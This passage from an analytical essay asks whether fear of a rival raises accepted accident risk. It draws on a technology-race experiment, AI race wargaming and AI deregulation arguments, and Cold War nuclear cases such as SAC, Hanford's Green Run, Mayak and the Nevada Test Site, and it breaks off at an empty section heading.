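Fernández Domingos and Han built a contest that looks more like a technology race. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either a Safe move, which took them forward one step, or an Unsafe move, which took them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

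The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who played Unsafe half the time and won would face a 30% risk. Losers ran no risk, and a setback never harmed the other player.

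Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-toss gambles, would predict Unsafe play. But in the main regressions, which cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, people played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

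Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that behaviour did not match their model. Its members played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the 60% group or the 90% group. So people did respond to the size of the risk, though not to the difference between 60% and 90%.

The researchers then explored the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe move were roughly twice as high after the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round. This pattern was weaker and just missed statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others.

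The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has much weaker support. It depends on a version of the analysis that includes each person's first move and lets the effect of position vary with what both players have just done. In that version, being a step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third if both players had just played Safe (p = 0.048). The result is not significant if the first move is left out. In the simplest version that includes position, people who were ahead played Unsafe slightly more often, although that result is not significant either.

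In this game, a player falls behind only by choosing Safe more often than the opponent. A player's position therefore partly reflects how cautious the two players already were, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Researchers could test for such an effect by assigning some players a handicap at random.

Even a firm result would not show that these players had lost their judgement, because some Unsafe play makes sense even in the riskiest group. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and only 7 if it was 90%. But even in the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe could expect about 99 units, because that player would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of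 a setback. Some Unsafe play makes sense in the mathematical models for much the same reason.

The experiment also cannot show that rivalry caused any of the risk-taking, because every player had a rival under the same rules. No player learned whether the opponent was friendly or hostile. The researchers interpret the results as fear of falling behind, but they inferred that fear from the players' moves and did not measure it.

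### Role-playing the race

A role-playing game can include governments, companies and several possible disasters, which a short online task can't. Over four years, facilitators oversaw 43 sessions of "Intelligence Rising", a game about how advanced AI might develop. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the facilitators' experience and conclude that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that the interests of companies and nations are hard to align.

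Facilitators who have watched many games can suggest how a race might go wrong, but their experience can't establish whether an adversary makes players accept more accident risk. To test that, researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without a hostile rival and compare the risks that players took. Even then, the players would be risking only imaginary accidents.

### From students to governments

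The stakes in these experiments were tiny. The card players competed for an extra dollar, and the largest bonus in the online race was £5. People might be far more careful with a nuclear weapon, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect of rivalry. But they may also understate it, because a hostile state could arouse much stronger feelings than an unfamiliar student whose hat identifies them as a rival, and even that can raise someone's heart rate. The experiments do not show whether the greater caution or the stronger feelings would have more effect.

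NFL coaches seem to have gambled a little more against rivals, which suggests that experience and high stakes do not remove the effect entirely. The effect was much smaller than in the laboratory, but the two studies measured such different choices that experience and stakes may not explain the gap.

The time available to decide is probably a more important difference. To and colleagues studied quick decisions in exciting settings, and suggest that rivalry might matter less when people decide in advance. Governments usually choose a test site or a launch date over weeks or months, with written advice and officials who can object. Physical arousal is a poor explanation for a policy that has been through that much review, but a better one for a choice made during a crisis, such as whether to skip a final check because an attack seems imminent.

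Committees have their own problems. Threat rigidity suggests that a frightened organisation may silence the people who would object, and a government can stay angry at an enemy for years. A player who copies an opponent's unsafe move in a game has also seen that move on the screen, whereas an official may have only a rumour that the rival has taken a safety shortcut. If the rumour is mistaken, both sides could start copying a risk that neither had taken.

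The experiments also leave out much of what makes accident risk a moral and political problem. A student who turns over one card too many loses his own points, and a reckless winner in the online race could lose only his own earnings. Officials can impose a risk on soldiers, neighbours of a test site or the whole world. They also seldom know the odds as precisely as someone counting cards, which makes wishful thinking easier.

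None of these studies tested officials or military officers who believed that a hostile state was gaining on them. In a direct test, researchers would give such people the same programme and safety evidence, and vary only whether they faced a hostile state, a commercial competitor or no rival. They would also need to ask each person how likely an accident was and how bad it would be to lose. Without those answers, they could not tell whether an official had reasoned soundly from a frightening belief or had judged badly.

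## The view that rivals are not the main cause

The race models and the experiments both start with a rival and examine its effect on people. Sceptics doubt that the rival matters so much. Some trace accidents to the complexity of modern machinery and of the organisations that run it. Others argue that an enemy gives armed forces a reason to be careful, or that leaders cite an enemy to defend plans they already had.

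### Accidents without an enemy

The company that ran the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania was not racing a rival when the station had an accident in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. The operators wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

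The sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory from such cases in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He calls a system complex when its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily detect, and tightly coupled when a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however hard its staff try to prevent one. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds another part that can fail or mislead operators.

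A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and American aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability" organisations had overlapping checks, constant training and leaders who put safety first. They also let the people closest to a problem act on it. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. If the Berkeley group is right, good management can prevent most of the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable, including in a force preparing for war.

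The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons program had ample money, disciplined crews and leaders who dreaded an accident, and no weapon had ever exploded by mistake, all of which seemed to fit the high-reliability theory. Because the good record might also have been luck, Sagan searched the archives for near misses. He found many, several from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

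On one night of that crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to take off. Pilots were starting down the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons when an officer drove out and signalled them to stop. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. He added that officers often had reasons to hide near misses or blame them on individuals, so their organisations learned less than they should have.

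Historians who look only for disasters can miss this. In *The SAC Mentality*, a dissertation on the culture of the American bomber force, Deaile (2007) writes that the crisis ended "without a serious incident".

Sagan's evidence counts against the idea that accidents require a reckless leader, but it does less to rule out rivalry as a cause. A bear climbing a fence could have set off a false alarm at any time, but this one nearly launched nuclear-armed fighters because the Air Force had sent them to Volk Field, ready to fly, during a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Fear of a surprise attack also led the bomber force to keep crews ready to take off within 15 minutes, which left little time to discover a mistake. Perrow can explain why a tightly coupled system fails, but not why officials wanted one. The reason is often money, as in a chemical plant, but for nuclear forces it was largely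 fear of the enemy.

The faulty wiring at Volk Field was also not an accepted risk, because nobody knew about it. Perrow may be right about where most accidents come from, but leaders may still accept more known dangers when they fear an enemy.

### A force that cannot afford to crash

An enemy can be a reason for caution, because a force that wrecks its own equipment cannot fight. The best evidence comes from Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would have carried out an American nuclear attack. General Curtis LeMay took it over in October 1948. Deaile reports that before he arrived it had more than 60 accidents per 100,000 flying hours. Two years after he took over, it had the lowest rate in the Air Force, and it won the service's flying-safety trophy for 1951 and 1952. Magzter's *General Curtis LeMay* puts the rate at about 9 by the end of 1956, though it is a popular magazine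 article and so a weak source for an exact figure.

Flying was becoming safer throughout the Air Force, so LeMay cannot take credit for the whole decline in SAC's accident rate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents*, the rate for the whole service was 44.22 in 1947 and first fell below 10 in 1959. That series counts only accidents that killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or did very costly damage, and SAC's figures may include lesser ones. Still, a general trend would not explain how SAC went from a terrible record to the best in the service within two years.

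LeMay thought many crashes happened because pilots ignored their checklists. He punished crews who skipped steps, even if they had never had an accident. Before each flight, aircraft commanders and flight engineers worked through a list of 600 items. A wing commander who lost an aircraft had to fly to headquarters and explain the loss to LeMay in person. LeMay, who thought the best pilots used checklists, grew tired of hearing that the pilot had been the best in the unit.

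The reason for all this was the need to prepare for war. Deaile writes that SAC had no aircraft to spare while it was getting ready to fight and might soon have to expand. SAC was far from ready. In January 1949 LeMay ordered every crew to make a simulated attack on an airfield in Dayton, Ohio, from 30,000 feet, and not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. Crews had been practising at about half that height, where their radar worked better. The standard procedures that prevented crashes also helped crews find their targets.

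Fear of the Soviet Union can't fully explain why SAC's accidents fell under LeMay. His predecessor, George Kenney, faced the same enemy while accidents were rising. The Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic test made war seem closer, but LeMay brought most of his methods from his commands in the Second World War. The threat helped him mainly because it led the Air Force to give SAC the first claim on money and skilled people. A less capable commander might have used both to fly more hours with the same bad habits.

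LeMay seems to have accepted hazards that prepared crews for war and tried to remove the ones that did not. He raised the number of practice bomb runs at SAC's radar sites from 1,000 a month to 8,000. He sent one wing of B-36 bombers to Greenland every February, when it was dark most of the time and 30 degrees below zero. The wing's commander, William Martin, had to fly 300 hours a month with bombers whose ten engines were hard to start. Once they were running, he recalled, "we flew them until practically all the engines quit". The accident rate per hour fell, but his crews were not necessarily safer overall.

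In 1957 and 1958, 49 B-47 jet bombers crashed and 122 people died, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-47's Deadly Dominance* (2013). Strategic Air Command's accident rate was still declining, but B-47 crews were flying far more. Their annual hours rose from about 105,000 in 1953 to a peak of 584,000 later in the decade. Rapid expansion had also put inexperienced men in a difficult aircraft. In a typical accident, the second pilot had perhaps 50 hours in the B-47.

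Some of the danger came directly from Soviet air defences. SAC trained crews to get past them by approaching very low and fast, pulling up into a half-loop, releasing the bomb and rolling away at the top. The B-47 was not designed for this. After a series of accidents, SAC cancelled the programme in March 1958, little more than a month after showing it to the public. Six more bombers broke apart on low-altitude flights in March and April, at least four of them because of metal fatigue.

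On 16 April the Air Force told reporters that it did not consider the accident rate "excessive or alarming", according to Military History Now's *Broken Bombers* (2018). Just over two weeks later it admitted to losing 14 B-47s and 34 crewmen since New Year. SAC reacted much more strongly than the April statement suggested. Commanders banned low-level flying and set strict limits on speed, weight and turns, and by January 1959 contractors had strengthened the wings of some 1,600 aircraft.

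Low-level bombing is a clear case of commanders accepting more danger because of an enemy. Yet Strategic Air Command pulled back within months, when crashes began to endanger the force itself, even though the Soviet Union had just launched its first satellites and seemed more dangerous than ever. The command could not deter the Soviet Union with bombers that fell apart in training, so the same threat that had raised the risk it accepted also limited that risk.

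### Reactors and warheads

The American and Soviet navies both built nuclear submarines in a hurry, with very different results. Hyman Rickover, who ran the American reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982, first had a full-scale reactor built on land in Idaho. In 1953 his engineers ran it for long enough to have taken a submarine across the Atlantic. USS *Nautilus* went to sea on nuclear power in January 1955. Rickover interviewed prospective officers himself and held posts in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so few people could overrule him. The US Navy reports that it has never had a reactor accident.

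The first Soviet nuclear submarine sailed under reactor power in 1958, more than three years after the American *Nautilus*. K-19, the first to carry ballistic missiles, joined the fleet in November 1960, the same month the first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles left on patrol. In July 1961, one of K-19's reactors lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so sailors went into the reactor compartment and welded one from spare pipes. Eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, later blamed haste and poor workmanship in the shipyard.

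This roughly matches some race models, in which the side that is ahead can be careful while the side that is behind gives up safety to catch up. But being behind does not explain the reactor explosion that killed ten men during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985, when the Soviet Union had more nuclear submarines than the United States. The bad habits had continued after the gap closed. Secrecy and the pressure to meet production plans probably did as much harm as the American lead.

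A lead did not make the Americans careful either. Being ahead gives an organisation time to work on safety, but someone still has to insist that it does. SAC had its worst accident rate when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The US Navy lost the submarine *Thresher* and all 129 people aboard in April 1963, and investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst and flooded the engine room. Rickover's rules covered the reactor but not the rest of the ship, so the navy applied two very different safety standards within one submarine, though the enemy and the lead were the same for both. The navy created a strict inspection programme for everything that kept water out only after the loss.

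The evidence from nuclear warheads is more mixed. Early bombs were fairly safe in storage because crews kept the nuclear core separate and inserted it only when they might need it. From the mid-1950s, designers began to seal the core inside the weapon so that it was always ready to use. But a fire or crash that set off the surrounding explosive might now start a chain reaction. Weapons scientists responded by trying to make warheads "one-point safe". Under the standard adopted in 1968, if the explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million.

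The work began long before that, in late 1955, when scientists started exploding devices in Nevada to see whether they were one-point safe. They continued with very small experiments at Los Alamos during the US moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. These were some of the tensest years of the Cold War, and officials could easily have cited the tension as a reason to delay the work.

Locks were more controversial. Many military officers disliked them because a failed lock, or a code that never arrived, could leave a bomb useless in war. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found allied aircraft carrying American bombs guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons stationed with the NATO allies in June 1962. The locks were chiefly meant to stop a rebellious officer or an ally from using a bomb without permission, which is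 not quite an accident because the use would be intentional.

One-point safety protected the bomb and the people around it without making it slower to use, whereas a lock could delay its use. If the sceptics are right that a threat encourages safety, it seems to encourage mainly measures that barely reduce readiness. Rivalry had also helped to create the hazards that both measures addressed, through the demand for weapons that were close to the enemy and ready for immediate use, so counting only the safety improvements leaves out part of its effect.

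### An enemy as an excuse

Leaders may also use an enemy to justify something they already wanted. The "missile gap" is often cited as an example. From 1957 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental missiles, and Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 election campaign. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalls in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that SAC's commander believed in August 1961 that the Soviets had about 1,000 missiles. The next month Ellsberg learned that they had four, while the United States had about 40. Even that month's official estimate, which had been sharply reduced, was higher than four.

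Some people had doubted the gap for years. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists co-written by Haydn Belfield, says that the Army and the Navy disagreed with the high estimates, but officials sidelined them and kept the true Soviet numbers secret long afterwards. The article warns of what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up "poorly matched to its security environment".

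The United States kept building after the missile gap disappeared, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only reason for the programme, the news in 1961 that there was no such lead should have shrunk it. Contracts, promises to Congress and the Air Force's ambitions did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. But the Soviet Union was still an enemy and built a large missile force later in the decade, so the programme's survival does not prove that the fear was false from the start.

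Deaile links SAC's practice of keeping bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's article on the B-47, SAC had already set 1 October as the date to start trying to keep a third of its bombers on such alert. Sputnik may have helped SAC win support for the alert and expand it, but it could not have been the original reason. LeMay and his staff had worried about surprise attack for years, so SAC was not simply inventing a threat to justify the plan.

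In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield argues that Leo Szilard and Ellsberg each joined a race that did not exist. Szilard, a physicist, pressed for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one, but Germany decided against an all-out bomb project. Ellsberg worked on American nuclear strategy because he believed in the missile gap, but the Soviet Union decided in 1958 against a large early build-up of intercontinental missiles. Ellsberg later called his part in the race the greatest mistake of his life.

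These were honest errors, so they are poor evidence that threats are excuses. If Szilard and Ellsberg acted because they believed in a threat, that belief strongly affected them even though the threat was exaggerated. Belfield chose the two cases as warnings and does not claim that they show how often people imagine races. American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came the next month. Szilard also had to decide without knowing what the Germans would do. Because a Nazi bomb was possible, starting work may have been right even if a race was unlikely.

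Both stories, like Rotblat's, are about building a weapon, not accident risk. The argument that someone is citing a rival to get rid of safety rules is more recent.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues that governments and AI companies have embraced a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He thinks giving up oversight would not bring the benefits its supporters expect, because capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, regulation often does little to slow innovation, and deregulation gives more people access to dangerous tools. He concludes that the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight, politicians who want a simple story, and a public ready to see competition everywhere.

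His best evidence is a set of notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, prepared for a Senate hearing in 2018. In them, Zuckerberg described American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The hearing was about privacy, but the threatened breakup was an antitrust remedy. When a company cites the same foreign rival to oppose quite different kinds of regulation, it is reasonable to suspect that it is more worried about the regulation than about the rival.

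China's regulation of AI also gives some reason to doubt that rivals are the main cause. In 2023 its government dropped a plan to require licences in advance for generative AI services, a decision that Abiri and the scholars he cites link partly to competition. But it kept security assessments and strict rules on content, including adherence to "core socialist values". If competition required the government to remove every obstacle, we would expect those rules to have been at risk too. The government seems to have given up the controls it could do without and kept the ones it valued for other reasons. Abiri admits, however, that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and revised rules.

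Abiri's argument from failure is weaker. A policy can be mistaken without being insincere, as Szilard and Ellsberg found out. Abiri also writes that security concerns, and not only commercial interests, are central to the race argument in America. An executive may sincerely fear China and also dislike paperwork. People rarely examine a fear closely when it justifies what they already wanted.

Sceptics who make the pretext argument also have to concede that the threat changes somebody's decision, even if it leaves the executive's own tolerance for risk unchanged. A company would gain nothing by mentioning China as an excuse if voters and legislators were no more willing to accept danger when they felt threatened.

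That concession has limits, because an excuse can work without making anyone more tolerant of accidents. It can make critics afraid of looking unpatriotic, or give a legislator who already opposed regulation a more respectable reason for voting against it. An excuse can also fail. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation invoked China, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but it never became law.

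One can tell a pretext from a real fear by looking at what people wanted before the rival appeared and what they want after it fades. Someone who wanted looser rules all along, and finds a new reason whenever the old one stops persuading people, was probably not moved by fear of the rival. The people they persuaded may well have been, and in a democracy those people often decide how much risk the country accepts.

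## Nuclear weapons: did accepted risk rise and fall with the threat?

Nuclear history allows before-and-after comparisons because its threats have fairly clear dates. The fear of a German bomb ended in late 1944, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American officials made decisions about fallout and accidents before and after both dates, and many of their papers are now public.

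### Trinity after the German threat

According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get an atomic bomb. They made no great effort to alert the Americans and failed to persuade them. American officials became confident of this only in late 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos found that the German work had never progressed beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942.

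Rotblat resigned on that news. He had long doubted that Germany could succeed, but he said he "could not be sure" the Germans would not find a shortcut (Underwood 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). He also resigned because conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had convinced him that the bomb would probably start an arms race, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then physicists had all but dismissed the idea that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but they expected fallout. Two of them, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned in June that radioactive dust might fall on people downwind. The army kept soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate ranches and small towns, but told the residents nothing.

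Truman was about to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, and Groves wanted a result from the Trinity test before the talks began on 17 July. The project's meteorologist would have preferred a later date. Thunderstorms crossed the site on the night of the test, so the scientists waited about an hour and a half for the rain to pass and then fired. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Report by the Director of Military Application*, officials wrote in December 1950 that Trinity had followed "a rigid schedule as was necessary for military reasons". They thought a later test could be much safer if engineers paved the ground, built a higher tower and waited for the best weather.

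Five days after Trinity, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, told Groves that the fallout had been potentially very dangerous across a band about 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test take place at least 150 miles from where anyone lived.

So the end of the German threat did not make officials noticeably more careful. The war with Japan is the obvious explanation. Each week of fighting killed more people, and American forces were due to invade in November. Haste could still prevent a large loss, though not the one officials had feared when the project began.

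The war with Japan better explains why officials wanted the test that summer than why they chose 16 July, since waiting for better weather would have delayed the plutonium bomb by only a few days. The date owed a good deal to the Potsdam conference, where Truman would be bargaining with an ally that some Americans already saw as the next enemy. Many of the project's scientists had begun to fear a post-war arms race instead of a German bomb, as the CERN Courier describes. Trinity is therefore a poor test of whether people accept less risk once a threat is gone, because new reasons to hurry had replaced the German threat before anyone had to decide.

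### Hanford in war and peace

A better test comes from Hanford, the plant in Washington State that made the plutonium for the Trinity bomb. To extract plutonium, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine through tall chimneys. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994, calculated that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of the iodine between 1944 and 1947. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.) When the contractor, DuPont, proposed a practice evacuation during the war, Groves refused because the drill would have given away the secret.

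In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission appointed a panel to review safety at its plants. The panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". Officials seldom say so plainly that a threat had justified a risk and that the risk should end once the threat has passed. By 1949 Hanford's daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

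Some of the improvement came from better knowledge and equipment. In 1948 Hanford began to fit scrubbers that removed about 90% of the iodine from the exhaust. But the plant also let its fuel cool for longer, which required no new technology. Iodine-131 decays by half every eight days, so only about one part in 2,400 is left after 90 days. In 1945 a longer wait would have delayed the first bombs. Once production was running steadily, the same wait barely reduced output, so the new managers gave up much less by being cautious, and they also considered caution more urgent.

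Officials then reversed these precautions for one night. After the first Soviet test, the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants and estimate their output from the gases they released. It had already flown instruments past Hanford three times, but the plant's emission controls kept them from detecting anything from more than two miles away. On 25 October 1949, two months after the test, the Air Force, the Commission and General Electric, which now ran Hanford, agreed to release more gas.

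In the early hours of 3 December, workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and left the scrubbers off. After 16 days a quarter of the iodine remains, about 600 times as much as after 90 days. Roughly 8,000 curies of iodine escaped in what became known as the Green Run. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, puts the total release of radioactive material at almost 28,000 curies and confirms that the plant relaxed some safety procedures on purpose.

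The planners had specified weather that would dilute the plume before it touched the ground. The weather turned out badly, but Jack Healy, a radiation-safety specialist at Hanford, decided to go ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The plume hung over the area for days. Contamination on plants reached 400 times the level that experts then considered safe for livestock to eat indefinitely. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* traces the contamination from Kettle Falls, near the Canadian border, to Klamath Falls in Oregon.

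Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, called the danger to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff "would resist a proposed repetition". He and Healy knowingly accepted some extra risk. But neither knew that people, especially children, get most of their radioactive iodine from the milk of cows that graze on contaminated grass, so they imposed more risk than they realized.

The benefit of the Green Run was doubtful. The instruments picked up the gases more than 100 miles away, but a plutonium plant gives off too little to detect from outside Soviet airspace, and flying inside it would have been dangerous. ACHRE found no mention of the Green Run in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work. The planners could not have known all of this beforehand, but it is hard to defend their decision as well judged.

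Of the American cases, the Green Run best isolates the effect of a rising threat, because the plant, the hazard and most of the people stayed the same. The Air Force began looking for ways to detect Soviet nuclear work in 1947, before the Soviet test, but the test made the intelligence urgent enough for officials to switch off the controls. Even so, they did not return to wartime practice. The Green Run released about 1% as much iodine as Hanford had in its three worst years.

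### The Soviet plutonium works

The Soviet Union took far greater risks at Mayak, its plutonium works in the Urals, where the first reactor started up in June 1948. Leaks forced the managers to shut it down in January 1949. They could drop the fuel into the pool below, which would damage uranium they could not replace, or pull it out through the reactor hall, which would expose the staff to radiation. They chose to save the uranium, and Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, helped sort the radioactive slugs himself.

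According to Soviet figures that became public four decades later, reactor workers at Mayak received an average of more than 90 rem in 1949, about three times the plant's annual limit. Mayak also poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied villages downstream with drinking water. By 1956 it had discharged nearly 3 million curies, most of it in 1950 and 1951.

Hanford and Mayak made plutonium by similar methods, but in the late 1940s Hanford was cutting its emissions while Mayak was increasing them. This fits the race models in which the side that is behind gives up safety to catch up. The managers knowingly accepted the risk to workers, since they measured the doses and carried on.

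Yet the Soviet Union differed from the United States in much more than its position in the race. Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret-police chief who ran the project, could have a manager shot for failing. Prisoners built the plant, and the villagers on the Techa had no way to object. Fear of America and fear of Beria both pushed managers to accept more risk, and nobody can now separate the two effects. The worst dumping also came after the first Soviet test, although the United States still had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union only a handful.

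### How an emergency site became permanent

The approval of the Nevada Test Site in December 1950 seems to follow the same pattern as the Green Run, with a refusal before the threat rose and consent afterwards. Truman put off a decision in August, when the Secretary of Defense first raised the matter. Gordon Dean won him over on 25 October, and the National Security Council ordered the final search on 14 November. China's great offensive in Korea began about ten days later. Truman declared a national emergency on 16 December and approved the site two days after that. Because the search was ordered before the offensive, it is doubtful that China's entry into the Korean War was the turning point it is often said to be. The offensive would still have made a refusal much harder.

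Officials understood the hazard fairly well. Los Alamos National Lab's *Discussion of radiological hazards associated with a continental test site* records the August meeting that Fermi and Teller attended. The panel judged that doses from a 25-kiloton bomb on a tower would stay within an "emergency tolerance" of 6 to 12 roentgens, except in a half-circle downwind that stretched 100 miles. The usual limit for nuclear workers was then 0.3 roentgens a week, so the emergency tolerance equalled 20 to 40 weeks of a worker's allowance. Fermi suggested warning people whose doses would be near the upper end of that range to stay indoors and take showers.

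In the Atomic Energy Commission's December report, staff described "rapid progress" in weapons development as the overriding need, and wrote that being close to the Los Alamos laboratory "could outweigh partial deficiencies in other respects". They preferred Nevada to Utah and New Mexico partly because it had the fewest people downwind. But Frenchman Flat, where the first tests took place, was only 65 miles from Las Vegas, though Warren had asked for 150 miles without inhabitants.

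It is harder to show that officials had become more willing to expose people to radiation. Before the Korean War, they had objected to tests at home mostly on other grounds. In 1948 the Commission's first chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed them on "policy and psychological considerations", and Eisenhower, then head of the army, worried about public fear. Technical advisers told officials in 1949 that tests could be harmless, and the advice in 1950 was, if anything, slightly less reassuring. The threat seems to have made officials more willing to risk alarming the public, at least as much as it changed their view of fallout.

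On 19 December, the day after Truman's approval, officials from three departments met to plan publicity that would calm the public. They agreed that the most important aim was "making the public feel at home with neutrons trotting around". Two members of the expert panel on radiation, including Fermi, asked to have their names left off the press release.

One phrase in the memorandum that Truman approved comes close to making safety depend on the enemy. The National Security Council wrote that questions about the largest explosions might be answered as knowledge increased "and as the world situation may develop". Since the world situation doesn't affect how far fallout travels, it could change the answers only by changing how much fallout a government would tolerate. The wording is loose, and the Council may have meant only that plans could change, but one would expect such a phrase if the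 risk it accepted rose and fell with the threat.

The first tests showed both haste and care. In November 1950 Los Alamos found possible flaws in devices it planned to explode in the Pacific the following spring, and wanted a few quick shots beforehand. One official called the series the "Hurry-Up Operation". Dean promised to review the fallout from each shot before approving the next, and made the largest one conditional on good results.

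But testing at the site continued after the emergency ended. In 1950 the Commission had thought that explosions of up to 25 kilotons would certainly be acceptable in the United States, and that explosions of up to 50 kilotons probably would be. In July 1957, four years after the fighting in Korea stopped, it set off a 74-kiloton explosion. Officials had found the site too useful to give up. After its first two and a half years, they credited it with speeding up weapons development by at least a year and possibly two.

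Another hazardous programme of the same years did end with the war. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum over the Utah desert in 65 tests of weapons meant to make land uninhabitable. It planned a single test of 100,000 curies for 1953, then cancelled the series. According to ACHRE, the next stage would have needed expensive new factories just as the end of the war brought budget cuts, and only the Army's Chemical Corps still wanted the weapons. The comparison with Nevada suggests that a fading threat ends a risky programme most easily when the programme has few supporters.

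### The test ban

Fallout became a political issue of its own in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. In September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks and open-air tests the following April.

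In July 1962 a nuclear test in Nevada called Small Boy contaminated milk in Utah with radioactive iodine. The highest level that monitors measured was 9,000 picocuries per litre, but other evidence indicated that milk in a few rural areas had reached 200,000. Officials had known for years that milk was the main danger, so they had less excuse than the planners of the Green Run.

A year later, in August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *U.S. Nuclear Testing from Project Trinity to the Plowshare Program* (Johnson, 1986) counts 18 series of atmospheric tests that the United States had carried out since 1946. The Nevada National Security Site (NNSS), as the test site is now called, reports that a hundred of the explosions were in Nevada.

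The treaty came only ten months after the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which suggests that accepted risk did not simply follow the threat. Relations had improved since the crisis, and both leaders had been badly frightened by how close they came to war. But the Soviet Union was better armed in 1963 than in 1950, when fear of it had helped to open the Nevada site.

The threshold formula from earlier helps explain the decision. A country that stops testing alone may fall behind, so testing seems to reduce the rival's chance of winning. If both countries stop, most of that reason for testing disappears, while the fallout remains a reason not to test. The treaty was also easy to check, because aircraft could detect debris from a Soviet explosion, as they had in 1949. Neither side had to give up much. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, supported the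 treaty on the condition that underground testing would continue, and the United States exploded hundreds more bombs beneath Nevada.

France and China, which were years behind the two leading powers, refused to sign the treaty. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. They had less experience of testing underground, so the treaty would have held back their weapons programs more. The leading powers could be careful partly because they had already taken the risks of atmospheric testing.

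### Bombers in the air

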